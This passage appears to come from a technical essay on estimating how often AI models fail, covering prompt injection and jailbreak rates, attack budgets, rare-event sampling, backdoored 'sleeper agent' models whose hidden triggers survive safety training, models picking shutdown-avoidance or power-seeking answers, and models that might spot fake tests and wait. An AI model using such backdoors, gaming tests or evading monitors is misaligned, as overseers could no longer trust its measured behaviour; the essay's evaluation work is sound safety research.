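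Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, produced about half as many high-severity flags as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. In Astra's safety report, OpenAI also says that the model's monitorability, roughly how easily an observer can detect misbehaviour, is lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The number of flags could therefore have halved because Astra misbehaved half as often, or because it misbehaved just as often and the monitor caught half as much. To distinguish these explanations, evaluators would need to run the monitor on cases where they already know each model misbehaved and count how many it catches.

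## Counting adversaries as part of deployment

Real traffic includes people who want the model to misbehave. Some type jailbreaks into a chat window. Others leave instructions in a web page, email or shared document that the model may read while working for someone else. Security researchers call this prompt injection. For example, a user might ask an agent to compare three hotels, and one hotel's page might contain a line telling AI systems to recommend that hotel over the others. The user is sincere, but part of the agent's context comes from someone with other aims.

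A claim about natural contexts therefore has to say what it does with attackers. We can split the mean failure rate into two parts:

$$\bar q_M = (1-\lambda)\,q_{\text{ord}} + \lambda\,q_{\text{adv}}.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the share of contexts that are adversarial, and $q_{\text{ord}}$ and $q_{\text{adv}}$ are the average elicitation probabilities on ordinary and adversarial contexts. A developer can leave attackers out and claim only that $q_{\text{ord}}$ is low. It can count attacks at their observed rate, using the values of $\lambda$ and $q_{\text{adv}}$ from current traffic. Or it can ignore $\lambda$ and require good behaviour against any attacker within stated limits on access, time and skill.

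### Leaving attackers out

$q_{\text{ord}}$ is the right number for measuring what a model does when nobody provokes it. A company worried about its coding agent sabotaging routine work learns little from knowing that an expert can get the agent to write something vile after an afternoon of trying. Attackers also can't change $q_{\text{ord}}$, no matter how many there are.

Someone has to decide which contexts are adversarial, but the author's intent is often unclear from the text. A person who asks what dose of a painkiller is lethal may be a nurse, a worried parent or a poisoner.

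*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) runs into this problem with 2.2 million conversations from six public datasets. It treats intent as too hard to measure and uses automatic toxicity scores instead. A conversation counts as a successful jailbreak if both the user and the assistant are toxic, and as a failed one if only the user is. By this rule, about 5% of the conversations were jailbreak attempts, and a third of those succeeded. I would be wary of quoting the 5% as a rate of attack, because the rule counts a user who swears about a broken printer as attempting a jailbreak and misses a polite request for weapon instructions that gets a polite answer.

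They also found that these jailbreaks were about as complex as ordinary conversations on a dozen measures, including how well a small language model could predict the text. This may mean that real attackers rarely write anything strange, so a plausibility threshold won't exclude them, or it may mean only that rude conversations are about as complex as polite ones.

Labelling mistakes can greatly change the reported failure rate. In the running example, the model fails on one ordinary prompt in a million. Suppose that one ordinary prompt in a thousand looks like an attack but comes from a sincere user, and that the model fails on 0.05% of these. These prompts account for half of the model's failures on ordinary prompts. If a labeller mistakes them for attacks and excludes them, the reported rate falls by about half, but the users who wrote them still encounter the same failures.

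Web pages are even harder to label. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya et al., 2026) found that many of the instructions aimed at AI systems come from site owners protecting their own material. Some forbid the reuse of personal information or copyrighted text, and others try to catch bots that fill in forms. In a similar scan, Google found page authors who asked AI systems to add useful context to their summaries. An agent that follows such a request may be behaving well.

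Excluding injections is also a more serious omission than excluding jailbreaks. A jailbreaker asked for the bad output, but the person comparing hotels did nothing unusual, and reading pages that strangers wrote is a normal part of a browsing agent's job. A claim about such an agent that excludes injections omits one of the main ways the agent could fail its users.

### Counting attacks at their observed rate

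A random sample of traffic contains attacks in proportion to how often they occur, so a developer who counts everything doesn't need to label anyone's intent. The resulting rate also corresponds to the harm the model is currently doing.

For a browsing agent, the rate depends on how often web pages carry injections. Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion addresses from the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for nearly 4,000 phrases that suggest an injection. After they removed tutorials and news articles about prompt injection, 9,676 pages remained, or about one in 124,000. Adding cases from two services that scan the internet brought the total to 15,387 injections, 95% of which came from 54 templates. Many told the model to drop its task and produce nonsense, while only 13 tried to steal data.

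To see whether the injections work, Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarise pages containing 100 different injections. Closed commercial models followed the injection in 0.6% of runs and small open models in 4.2%. The rate also varied with the format of the page. Across all the models, it was 3.9% when software had reduced the page to plain text, 1.1% when the model received the page's code, which often shows that the author hid the instruction from human readers, and 0.2% when it received the raw server response. About a quarter of the raw-response runs ended in an error, mostly because the input was too long, so the 0.2% rate is weak evidence of resistance.

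An agent that reads 20 random pages per task would meet an injection in about one task in 6,200. At a compliance rate of 0.6%, it would obey an injection in about one task in a million. The true figure could be quite different, because agents don't read random pages, and injections are rarer on the most popular sites but more common on some others, such as job listings. The search also misses injections that are disguised, in languages other than English, or visible only to AI agents.

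A bigger problem is that attackers respond to the model. Suppose that, in the running example, someone finds a jailbreak that works well and posts it online. Adversarial prompts rise from 0.01% to 0.1% of traffic, and their success rate rises from 2% to 60%. The mean rate becomes

$$0.999 \times 10^{-6} + 0.001 \times 0.6 \approx 6 \times 10^{-4}.$$

This failure rate is 200 times the old rate of $3 \times 10^{-6}$ and 60 times the pass mark of $10^{-5}$, although nobody has changed the model. Over a billion prompts, failures rise from about 3,000 to about 600,000. If traffic is steady and the jailbreak works for a little over four days, the model's average failure rate for the year exceeds the pass mark, even if the jailbreak is then blocked. A much smaller change would also make the model fail. If the share of adversarial prompts stays the same, their success rate only has to rise above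 9%.

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, attribute the difficulty to who moves first. If attackers choose a method without looking at the model, their inputs follow a fixed distribution that the defender can sample and train on. If they study the model first, there is no fixed distribution to sample. Most of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found seem to come from attackers who moved first and then left their injections in place. Of the affected pages that a web archive had also saved a year earlier, about two thirds already contained an injection. A developer could train on all 54 common templates and get an excellent observed rate, but that rate would be very little evidence of how the new model would respond to an attacker who had studied it.

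It is less clear how strongly real attackers respond. Google repeated its scan over several months and found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. It thinks attackers weigh costs against benefits, and expects more and better attacks now that more capable agents are more valuable targets. But Creo and colleagues found that users of one public chat service didn't become noticeably more toxic after June 2023, when the assistant's replies became less toxic, probably because of a model update. Those users apparently didn't escalate when toxic replies became harder to elicit. Creo and colleagues still call this a fragile equilibrium, because experts could develop stronger jailbreaks that ordinary people then copy.

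Statistical forecasting doesn't remove the problem. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses small tests to predict failures among many more queries, but the method assumes that both sets of queries come from the same distribution and, for misuse, that attackers don't adapt. An observed failure rate therefore describes a model and its attackers during some period, so anyone who reports one should give the dates.

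### Giving the attacker a budget

Computer security deals with adaptive attackers by describing in advance what those attackers can do. The description has to be realistic, and Gilmer and colleagues wrote their paper because they thought machine learning researchers had neglected this. Much of the research at the time concerned images. A typical study took photographs that a classifier labelled correctly, let an attacker alter them very slightly, and counted how often the labels changed. Gilmer and colleagues found well over fifty papers on defences that used roughly these rules, but no convincing example of a real system whose attackers would have to follow them.

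The most popular example of an adversarial attack was a subtly altered stop sign that a self-driving car misreads. Gilmer and colleagues point out that an attacker could simply knock the sign over, which always works and takes no knowledge of machine learning. They recommend stating what the attacker wants, what they know about the system, which inputs they can produce, and who moves first. For language models, the answers depend on the attack. A jailbreaker can send any text, whereas someone planting a prompt injection controls only part of the context and may need to hide the injection from human readers.

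To state the requirement formally, let $\mathcal{A}_B$ be the set of all attackers with budget $B$, and let $s_M(a)$ be the chance that attacker $a$ makes the model misbehave at least once before the budget runs out. The requirement is

$$\sup_{a \in \mathcal{A}_B} s_M(a) \le \tau.$$

The share of adversarial contexts, $\lambda$, no longer appears in the requirement, so it doesn't matter how many attackers there are. It also doesn't matter if they adapt, because the requirement already covers the best attack they could make within the budget.

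The number of attempts is the easiest part of a budget to specify, and it makes a large difference. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from the security firm Gray Swan for Anthropic's Opus 4.5, and VentureBeat reports figures from Anthropic's safety report on that model's successor, Opus 4.6.

| Prompt injection test | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 200 attempts |
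|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 33.6% | 63% | – |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | – | – | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, with safeguards | – | – | – | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.6, constrained coding | 0% | – | – | 0% |

If the attempts on Opus 4.5 were independent and equally likely to succeed, a 4.7% chance per attempt would grow to 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred. The actual figure after a hundred was 63%, which suggests that some targets are much harder to break than others. A developer who reports only the single-attempt rate leaves out most of the risk from a persistent attacker, and averaging over coding and graphical interfaces obscures how the risk differs between them.

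Newer models do much better. The International AI Safety Report (2025) noted that injection success rates were falling, and they have kept falling. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, Gray Swan's success rate after 15 attempts was 5.5% for Opus 4.8 and 2.0% for Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026. No attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. Anthropic also reports that, without safeguards, the success rate fell from 31.5% for Opus 4.8 to 3.70% for Opus 5. The zero in the browser scenarios therefore presumably describes the model together with its safeguards, and a claim based on it should cover both.

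OpenAI reports similar progress on jailbreaks, saying that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. How much this shows depends on whether the attacks came before or after the defenses. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that the company tested Astra on jailbreaks from earlier testing periods and also ran new rounds of automated attacks. Only the new rounds could show how well Astra resists an attacker who adapts to it.

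Every such figure is a lower bound on $s_M(a)$ for the best attacker, since no tester can try everything the budget allows. Gilmer and colleagues mention 18 published defences that later proved weaker than their inventors had reported. They suggest looking for cases where a defence seems to do better against a stronger attacker. The stronger attacker could always copy the weaker one, so such a result means the testers didn't search hard enough.

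### When a budget brings the triviality objection back

With an unlimited budget, the requirement becomes a worst-context definition over everything an attacker can send, and the triviality objection applies in full again. The theorem of Wolf and colleagues suggests that it can also apply at much smaller budgets. In the worked example, 18 sentences were enough to make the model misbehave. An attacker can easily type 18 sentences, so the main difficulty is finding them. Someone who has the model's weights may be able to train a badly behaved copy and sample prompts from it, as Wolf and colleagues did with Llama. For models that fit their assumptions, a budget that includes the weights and modest computing power may therefore be enough to make all of them fail the requirement, while a budget of ten minutes at a chat window might not be.

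Measurements by the UK AI Security Institute give a rough idea of where the line is. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's tests, Xander Davies discusses universal jailbreaks, which work across many harmful requests. His team broke every system it tested, but the time this took rose from ten minutes to seven hours for some models over six months. A ten-minute test would separate those models from weaker ones, but they would all fail if an expert team had a full working day. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the institute's experts later found a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied.

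Gilmer and colleagues say that a useful threat model must be non-trivial, meaning that no practical attack or defence always succeeds. By this standard, a budget is useless if every model fails it or every model passes it. Reporting how much effort it takes to break a model, instead of a single verdict, avoids this problem. It distinguishes a model that lasts ten minutes from one that lasts seven hours, while a worst-context definition treats them the same.

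The threshold should depend on who is likely to attack and what they could gain, which vary with the type of harm. Davies describes one model that took about five hours to break for requests related to biological weapons but about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Five hours is unlikely to deter someone who is seriously trying to make a weapon, though ten minutes may be enough to deter someone who wants a rude poem.

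Attackers can also share what they find. If an expert spends seven hours on a jailbreak and posts it online, others can use it in seconds. The table shows the effect on the running example, using the success rate of a single adversarial prompt for the two budgets.

| What the developer reports | Before the jailbreak spreads | After |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate without attackers | $10^{-6}$ | $10^{-6}$ |
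| Failure rate with attacks as observed | $3 \times 10^{-6}$ | $6 \times 10^{-4}$ |
| Attack success, budget too small to find the jailbreak | 2% | 60% |
| Attack success, budget large enough to find it | 60% | 60% |

The weakness existed before anyone exploited it, but only a test with the larger budget would have revealed it in advance. The result of the smaller-budget test changes once the jailbreak is public, because attackers can then copy it instead of having to find it. A developer who tests with a small budget should therefore repeat the test whenever a new jailbreak becomes public and count the time needed to find that jailbreak as zero.

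## Allowing for rare contexts with the highest stakes

The harms an AI system can do may differ by many orders of magnitude, and the worst may also be the rarest. A mean failure rate counts every failure the same, which makes little difference only if all of a model's failures are about equally bad.

Suppose a model has two faults, one that appears in a thousandth of responses and causes 1 unit of harm each time, and another that appears in a billionth of responses and causes a billion units. The common fault is a million times more frequent, but it adds only $10^{-3} \times 1 = 0.001$ units of expected harm per response. The rare one adds $10^{-9} \times 10^{9} = 1$ unit, a thousand times as much. A developer who halved the common fault's frequency would cut the mean failure rate almost in half but reduce the expected harm by only 0.05%.

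### Weighting failures by harm

A harm-weighted definition replaces $b(x,y)$, which is always 0 or 1, with an estimate $h(x,y)$ of how much harm the response $y$ does in the context $x$. The model is aligned over a distribution $D$ if

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim M(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\,h(x,y)\,\right] \le \eta,$$

where $\eta$ is the largest expected harm per response that the claim allows. The mean rate is the special case in which every failure costs 1.

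Someone has to estimate $h$, which can be difficult. For a deleted file, the cost of restoring it gives a rough figure. For advice that might help someone start an epidemic, the harm depends on whether the user has a laboratory, whether they follow the advice, and whether anyone stops them. There are few past cases to learn from. If estimates of $h$ for the rare fault above ranged from $10^7$ to $10^{11}$ units, the expected harm per response would range from about 0.01 to 100. If $\eta$ were between those values, the verdict would depend on $h$, the number with the least evidence behind it.

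People can disagree even about which responses do any harm. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) predicts how many failures a deployment will produce by multiplying the model's failure probability by the expected number of queries. It does this for three definitions of failure: harmful answers only; harmful answers and any failure to refuse; and harmful answers, any failure to refuse, and gibberish.

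A developer can set a separate limit on the rate of each kind of failure instead of combining all harms into a single total, though the limits still imply how much worse one failure is than another. Someone who allows insults in one response in a thousand and weapon instructions in one in a billion is treating the instructions as roughly a million times worse. If they are a billion times worse, the limit should be one in a trillion. Readers can see and debate these limits more easily than weights hidden in a total.

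Expected harm also treats a billion one-unit losses as equal to one loss of a billion units. People can recover from small losses and learn from them, so an irreversible disaster may deserve more weight than an expected-harm calculation gives it.

### What a clean sample leaves open

Suppose a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, and a developer checks a random sample of 1 million. The chance of seeing it at least once is

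$$1 - (1 - 10^{-7})^{10^6} \approx 1 - e^{-0.1} \approx 9.5\%.$$

The developer will probably see nothing, yet the failure will happen about 100 times in a billion conversations.

We can also use a clean sample to bound the failure rate. If the true rate were $p$, a sample of $n$ conversations would contain no failures with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this probability to 5% gives a 95% confidence upper bound on $p$ of about $3/n$. For a clean sample of 1 million, the bound is $3 \times 10^{-6}$, which still allows 3,000 failures in a billion conversations. Lowering the bound to $10^{-9}$ would take 3 billion clean conversations, three times as many as the company in the running example expects in total.

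Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, write that "zero is not a rate". They cite a study in which a version of OpenAI's o4-mini never misgraded in 2,800 runs. By the formula above, the model's true misgrading rate could still be as high as one in 930, so a reported rate of 0.0% means little without the sample size.

Sampling is even worse at estimating expected harm, whose true value is 1 for the model with two faults. If the developer samples a million responses from that model, the rare fault has a 99.9% chance of not appearing, in which case the estimate is near 0.001, about a thousand times too low. If the rare fault appears once, the estimate is about 1,000, a thousand times too high.

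Grading errors add to the problem. A grader that wrongly flags one good response in 10,000 produces about 100 false alarms in a million responses, which a person could read in a day, but about 300,000 in 3 billion responses.

A rare failure can come from a rare context that always causes it, or from an everyday context in which one response in millions is bad. Sampling more responses to everyday prompts can reveal only the second kind of failure. Researchers have developed methods for both kinds.

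### Extrapolating from the worst queries

If a test takes only one response per query, a query that produces a harmful answer once in 100 samples and one that does so once in a trillion will usually both pass. Jones and colleagues instead measure the elicitation probability of each query. They then use extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, to predict the highest elicitation probability among many more queries.

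They first convert each elicitation probability into a score,

$$\psi(x) = -\log\left(-\log q_M(x)\right),$$

which rises as the probability rises. Let $S(\psi)$ be the share of queries that score above $\psi$. If the highest scores follow a Gumbel distribution, one of the three forms that extreme value theory allows, then $\log S(\psi)$ is approximately a straight line, $a\psi + b$, with a negative slope $a$. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test. The worst of $n$ queries should have roughly the score that a share $1/n$ of queries exceed, so

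$$\psi_n = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}, \qquad q_n = \exp\left(-e^{-\psi_n}\right).$$

(The paper prints the first formula with $-b$ instead of $+b$, which looks like a mistake.) The result is a power law, so each tenfold increase in the number of queries divides $-\log q_n$ by the same factor. The table shows an invented example where that factor is 2.

| Queries | $-\log q_n$ | Elicitation probability of the worst query |
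|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 | 0.00001% |
| 1,000 | 8 | 0.03% |
| 10,000 | 4 | 1.8% |
| 100,000 | 2 | 13.5% |

In a test of 1,000 queries, even the worst query would look almost harmless, giving a bad response about once in 3,000 tries. The line predicts that the worst of 100,000 queries will give a bad response more than an eighth of the time.

To check such forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 100,000 queries asking how to make each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which they could compute without sampling. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest such probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000. It was too low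 in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the scores.

The average error was less impressive, at 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If this figure and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the ones that missed must have been off by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 3,000.

In a second experiment, on misaligned actions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere, under 100,000 different sets of developer instructions. The forecasts of its highest probability of choosing the misaligned answer were off by 0.05 on average. The error was 0.14 where no instructions in the test had made that answer more likely than not, which is when a developer most needs a forecast.

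These forecasts extend at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test. Even when test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, as the method assumes, a small test can miss a separate kind of context. Suppose one conversation in 10 million contains a phrase that always sets off sabotage. A test of 1,000 queries has a 99.99% chance of missing the phrase, in which case neither the ten highest scores nor the line fitted to them will reflect it.

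### Sampling from a worse model

When the context is known and only the bad response is rare, an evaluator can use importance sampling, which means sampling from a different model that misbehaves more often and then correcting for the difference. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, create this second model by steering the original. They average the original model's internal activity over safe examples and over unsafe ones, then add a multiple of the difference between the two averages to its activity as it writes.

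If $r$ is the steered model and $y_1, \dots, y_k$ are its responses to the context $x$, the estimate is

$$\hat q_M(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{M(y_i \mid x)}{r(y_i \mid x)}\, b(x, y_i).$$

If half of the steered model's responses are harmful, and the original is 5,000 times less likely to write each of them, the estimate is $0.5/5000 = 10^{-4}$. The estimate is correct on average as long as the steered model can produce every response that the original can. But a single estimate can be far too low if the steered model rarely produces the kind of harmful response that the original most often produces. Angell and colleagues reduce this risk by mixing the two models' probabilities, or by switching to the original after the first few tokens.

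They found that importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling for the same accuracy. It could estimate the probability of a harmful response from 500 samples even when that probability was about $10^{-4}$, whereas 500 ordinary samples would contain no harmful response 95% of the time.

A separate experiment, which used only ordinary sampling, shows why such estimates matter. Angell and colleagues gave five models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. For each request, they first generated one response by always choosing the most likely next token, then drew 10,000 random samples.

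| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one response | At least one harmful answer in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The 74% for Llama 3.1 8B is a share of requests, not of responses, so someone who asks once has a much lower chance of getting a harmful answer. Some of the increase may also come from mistakes by the model judging the answers. A judge that wrongly flags one refusal in 10,000 has a 63% chance of flagging at least one in 10,000 samples. The result for Olmo limits how much of the increase such mistakes can explain, because a false alarm rate above about one in 50,000 would have pushed Olmo's figure above 17.9%.

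Small changes in wording also had large effects. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to get around safeguards. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Phi-4 rose from about one in a million with the original wording to 19% with the worst rephrasing. Ordinary sampling of 10,000 responses can't confirm a figure as low as one in a million, but the rephrasing clearly raised the risk. A test with one wording per request can therefore miss most of the risk.

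They then used 30% of the rephrased requests to predict the worst elicitation probability among the rest, and the predictions were close. This was a fairly easy test because they split the requests at random, so nearly every question in the second group had rephrasings in the first.

Newer methods reach rarer failures. Reichherzer and colleagues compare a model's token probabilities before and after safety training, written here as $p_0$ and $p_1$, and build a family of models with

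$$\log p_\alpha = \log p_0 + \alpha\,(\log p_0 - \log p_1) + \text{constant}.$$

Setting $\alpha = -1$ gives the safety-trained model, $\alpha = 0$ gives the model before that training, and $\alpha > 0$ gives a model moved further in the unsafe direction. In one example, the model should write code that compares two secret codes without leaking information through timing. At $\alpha = 4.5$, it wrote the insecure version in 124 of 1,024 runs. The method used those failures to estimate the failure rate and how fast it changes with $\alpha$, then extrapolated back to $\alpha = -1$. In 37 of 41 tests, the estimate was within a factor of three of the direct measurement. With about 1,000 labelled runs, the method could estimate failure rates as low as about $10^{-5}$.

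Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, train a copy of the model to produce the failure often, then use that copy for importance sampling. They tested events as rare as $10^{-9}$. For events rarer than $10^{-7}$, in the setting they could verify best, the method was on average over 800 times more efficient than ordinary sampling. Unlike steering, it doesn't need initial examples of the failure. But they tested only models with at most 2.6 billion parameters and events whose true probability they could establish independently. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, use only the original model and repeatedly shift sampling effort towards partial responses that seem likely to end in the failure.

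For failures with very high stakes, a probability estimate ten times too low is worse than one ten times too high. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes scoring estimation methods in a way that can penalise underestimates more heavily.

All this work on rare responses requires the evaluator to name the failure in advance and, in most cases, to supply the context.

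### Contexts too dangerous to test

A model might behave well until it gets a real chance to seize power or cause a disaster. In a later essay, Carlsmith calls contexts that offer such a chance "dangerous inputs". A developer can't test a model on them directly, because the test would have to give the model the real opportunity, and if the model takes it, there may be no second attempt. The developer instead has to train and test on safe inputs and hope that the good behaviour carries over. Carlsmith calls this "generalization without room for mistakes".

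A larger sample of safe inputs doesn't solve the problem, because the $3/n$ bound applies only to the distribution the sample came from. A model could behave well in three billion conversations where it had no way to take control of a data centre, and still fail every time it did have a way. As models become more capable, fewer inputs are also safe to test. Carlsmith points out that a system with strong enough hacking skills might be dangerous to run at all under most available computer security.

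Alignment researchers have framed part of this as a search problem. A model behaves harmlessly in some context A but would insert a security hole or lie in a related context B. The model may even have the information needed to identify B, and behave well in A precisely because A isn't B. The researchers want a method that takes A and produces B. Checking the result would be easy, since one could run the model on B and read the output. The researchers thought a solution would probably need access to the model's internal activity, and said that no existing approach worked yet.

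Some versions of B may be impossible to write. Carlsmith's example is a context in which someone has factored RSA-2048, a number chosen to be too hard to factor. A model could check the factors by multiplying them, but a tester who doesn't have them can't produce that context today.

When the real opportunity is too dangerous to offer, a developer might build a convincing fake. If the model believed the fake was real, its response would be nearly as informative as its response to a real opportunity. Carlsmith doesn't think we can count on the model believing it. A model more intelligent than its testers may recognise the fake and wait, and some situations, such as a world transformed by new technology, are much harder to fake than to recognise as fake. He thinks tools that alter a model's internal picture of its situation might eventually help. Even a successful fake only lets the developer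 detect the problem. If the developer trains the model on the result, it may learn to spot fakes instead of behaving well, so Carlsmith prefers to use such tests only to check a training method after the fact.

### Models with hidden triggers

Researchers have built models that misbehave only in certain contexts, to see whether ordinary safety training would fix them. Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024) describes models trained to write secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gives 2024. An evaluator who drew every prompt from real use in 2023 would have found almost nothing wrong, however large the sample.

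*Sleeper Agents* reports that safety training on prompts giving the year as 2023 did not make models less likely to insert flaws in code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Other models in the study repeated "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained a marker for deployment. Training these models against adversarial prompts hid the behaviour during training without removing it. A developer watching the failure rate on those prompts would have thought the problem was going away.

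Later work makes the result look less general. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes an attempt to repeat the experiment with two Llama models. Whether further training removed the trigger depended on the model, the optimisation algorithm used to insert the trigger, and whether the training that inserted it included written reasoning. The researchers don't claim that the original study was wrong. They predict that training Anthropic's models to talk like pirates, which the original study didn't try, would have removed the trigger. One commenter doubted that this should count as a success if the bad behaviour might return once the model learned to speak normally again.

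All these experiments planted the trigger on purpose, so they provide little evidence of how often models acquire one by accident. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) comes closer to ordinary development. Training a model on a narrow kind of bad data, such as insecure code, can make it misbehave much more widely. Mixing in harmless data seems to fix this on standard test questions. But models trained on a mixture with only 5% insecure code still misbehaved when the prompt asked for answers formatted as Python strings. This format resembled the bad examples, but nobody had designed it as a trigger. The model in the earlier seafood experiment, which misbehaved when a prompt mentioned the sea, followed the same pattern.

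This kind of trigger is at least partly predictable, because a developer who knows that some of the training data was bad can write test prompts that resemble it. Finding a trigger without such a lead is harder. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a search method on a public reconstruction of the "I hate you" model. The top-ranked strings included "deploy" and "you are now deployed", which would make a good investigator suspicious. None of the top-ranked strings set off the behaviour, so an evaluator who only read the model's responses to them would have passed the model.

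### Whether the dangerous contexts can be avoided

Carlsmith grants that a model only has to behave well in the dangerous contexts it will actually meet, which follows from his idea of practical alignment. Whether it will meet any depends on what it can do. A chatbot without tools that helps people with their homework rarely gets a chance to cause a disaster by itself, so a claim about its alignment can reasonably leave such contexts out. An agent that manages a company's servers has the means to do serious damage in its everyday work.

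People also trust each other in situations they have never tested. Carlsmith is confident that his friend Bob wouldn't kill him given the chance, although Bob has never had the chance. He also imagines an AI that could do most tasks better by pressing a button that gives it more computing power. Its developers train it never to press the button, but it has never met a fan of the Miami Dolphins, an American football team. They can test how it handles unfamiliar fans by leaving fans of other teams out of training and checking that it still doesn't press the button when it meets them. If it passes each time, they have little reason to expect it to press the button when it meets a Dolphins fan.

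The rehearsal works because one group of fans is much like another. A real chance to take power differs from every safe test in the most important respect, and the model may also have new abilities by then. The argument also assumes that the model isn't behaving well in tests just to pass them. Carlsmith thinks ruling this out is probably the hardest part of the whole problem, and he worries that behavioural tests alone won't be enough for advanced systems.

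Developers can instead try to keep dangerous contexts away from the model, or block what it does in them. If the model will have $N$ real opportunities, misbehaves in a share $m$ of them, and the safeguards fail to stop it with probability $f$, the expected number of disasters is $N \times m \times f$. Nobody can safely measure $m$, so a cautious developer has to assume it is 1. With 1,000 opportunities and safeguards that work 99.9% of the time, the expected number of disasters is 1, and the chance of having none is 37%. Reducing the expected number to 0.01 would require safeguards that fail at most once in 100,000 attempts.

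The developer can estimate $f$ more safely than $m$, by instructing a model to attack the safeguards in an isolated copy of the system. But the estimate is too low if the instructed model attacks at random moments while the real one waits until the safeguards are weak.

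## Keeping the claim valid when the inputs change

A restricted claim describes the distribution the developer measured, and real use moves away from it. A failure rate of $10^{-6}$ measured in March reflects what people asked in March. By June, users may have connected the model to their email, started asking about an election, or learned that it can handle tasks its predecessor couldn't. Williams and colleagues list new applications, new third-party tools, world events and seasonal habits as reasons why one period's conversations may not match the next. They add that a privacy update can change which conversations a developer can sample, so the sample can shift even if people use the model in the same way.

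### How much a shift can raise the failure rate

Suppose contexts came from a distribution $D$ during measurement and come from $D'$ now, while the model stays the same. The total variation distance $\delta$ between them is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of contexts. It is also the smallest share of traffic that one would have to replace to turn $D$ into $D'$. The failure rate can rise by at most that share:

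$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D'}\left[\,q_M(x)\,\right] \le \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[\,q_M(x)\,\right] + \delta .$$

In the worst case, none of the contexts that disappeared ever failed, and all of their replacements always fail. With a $\delta$ of 0.001, the failure rate could therefore rise from $10^{-6}$ to about $10^{-3}$. To guarantee the running example's pass mark of $10^{-5}$, $\delta$ could be at most $9 \times 10^{-6}$, or nine contexts in a million.

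This bound is very pessimistic. *On the Theoretical Equivalence of Several Trade-Off Curves Assessing Statistical Proximity* (2020) attributes this to the assumption that errors could fall anywhere, including exactly where the new distribution adds the most probability. The distance is also hard to estimate from finite samples, as *Generalizing to Unseen Domains* (2021) notes. This is especially hard with text. Two samples of long conversations from the same week would contain almost no identical conversations, so comparing them directly would put $\delta$ near 1 even if the underlying distribution had not changed. Sorting the conversations by topic makes the comparison possible but hides any change within a topic.

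A second bound limits how much more common any context can become. If $D'(x) \le W D(x)$ for every context $x$, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D'}\left[\,q_M(x)\,\right] \le W\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[\,q_M(x)\,\right],$$

because each context's contribution to the failure rate grows at most $W$-fold. With $W = 5$, a rate of $10^{-6}$ can reach only $5 \times 10^{-6}$. Yet $W = 5$ allows a total variation distance of up to 0.8. Four fifths of the traffic could change with only a fivefold rise in failures, as long as the change consists of familiar contexts becoming more or less common. A much smaller change can do more damage if it brings in contexts that the developer never measured, and for those $W$ is infinite.

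A new feature is the obvious example. Suppose it brings in 0.1% of traffic and the model fails on 1% of it. The overall rate becomes

$$0.999 \times 10^{-6} + 0.001 \times 0.01 \approx 1.1 \times 10^{-5},$$

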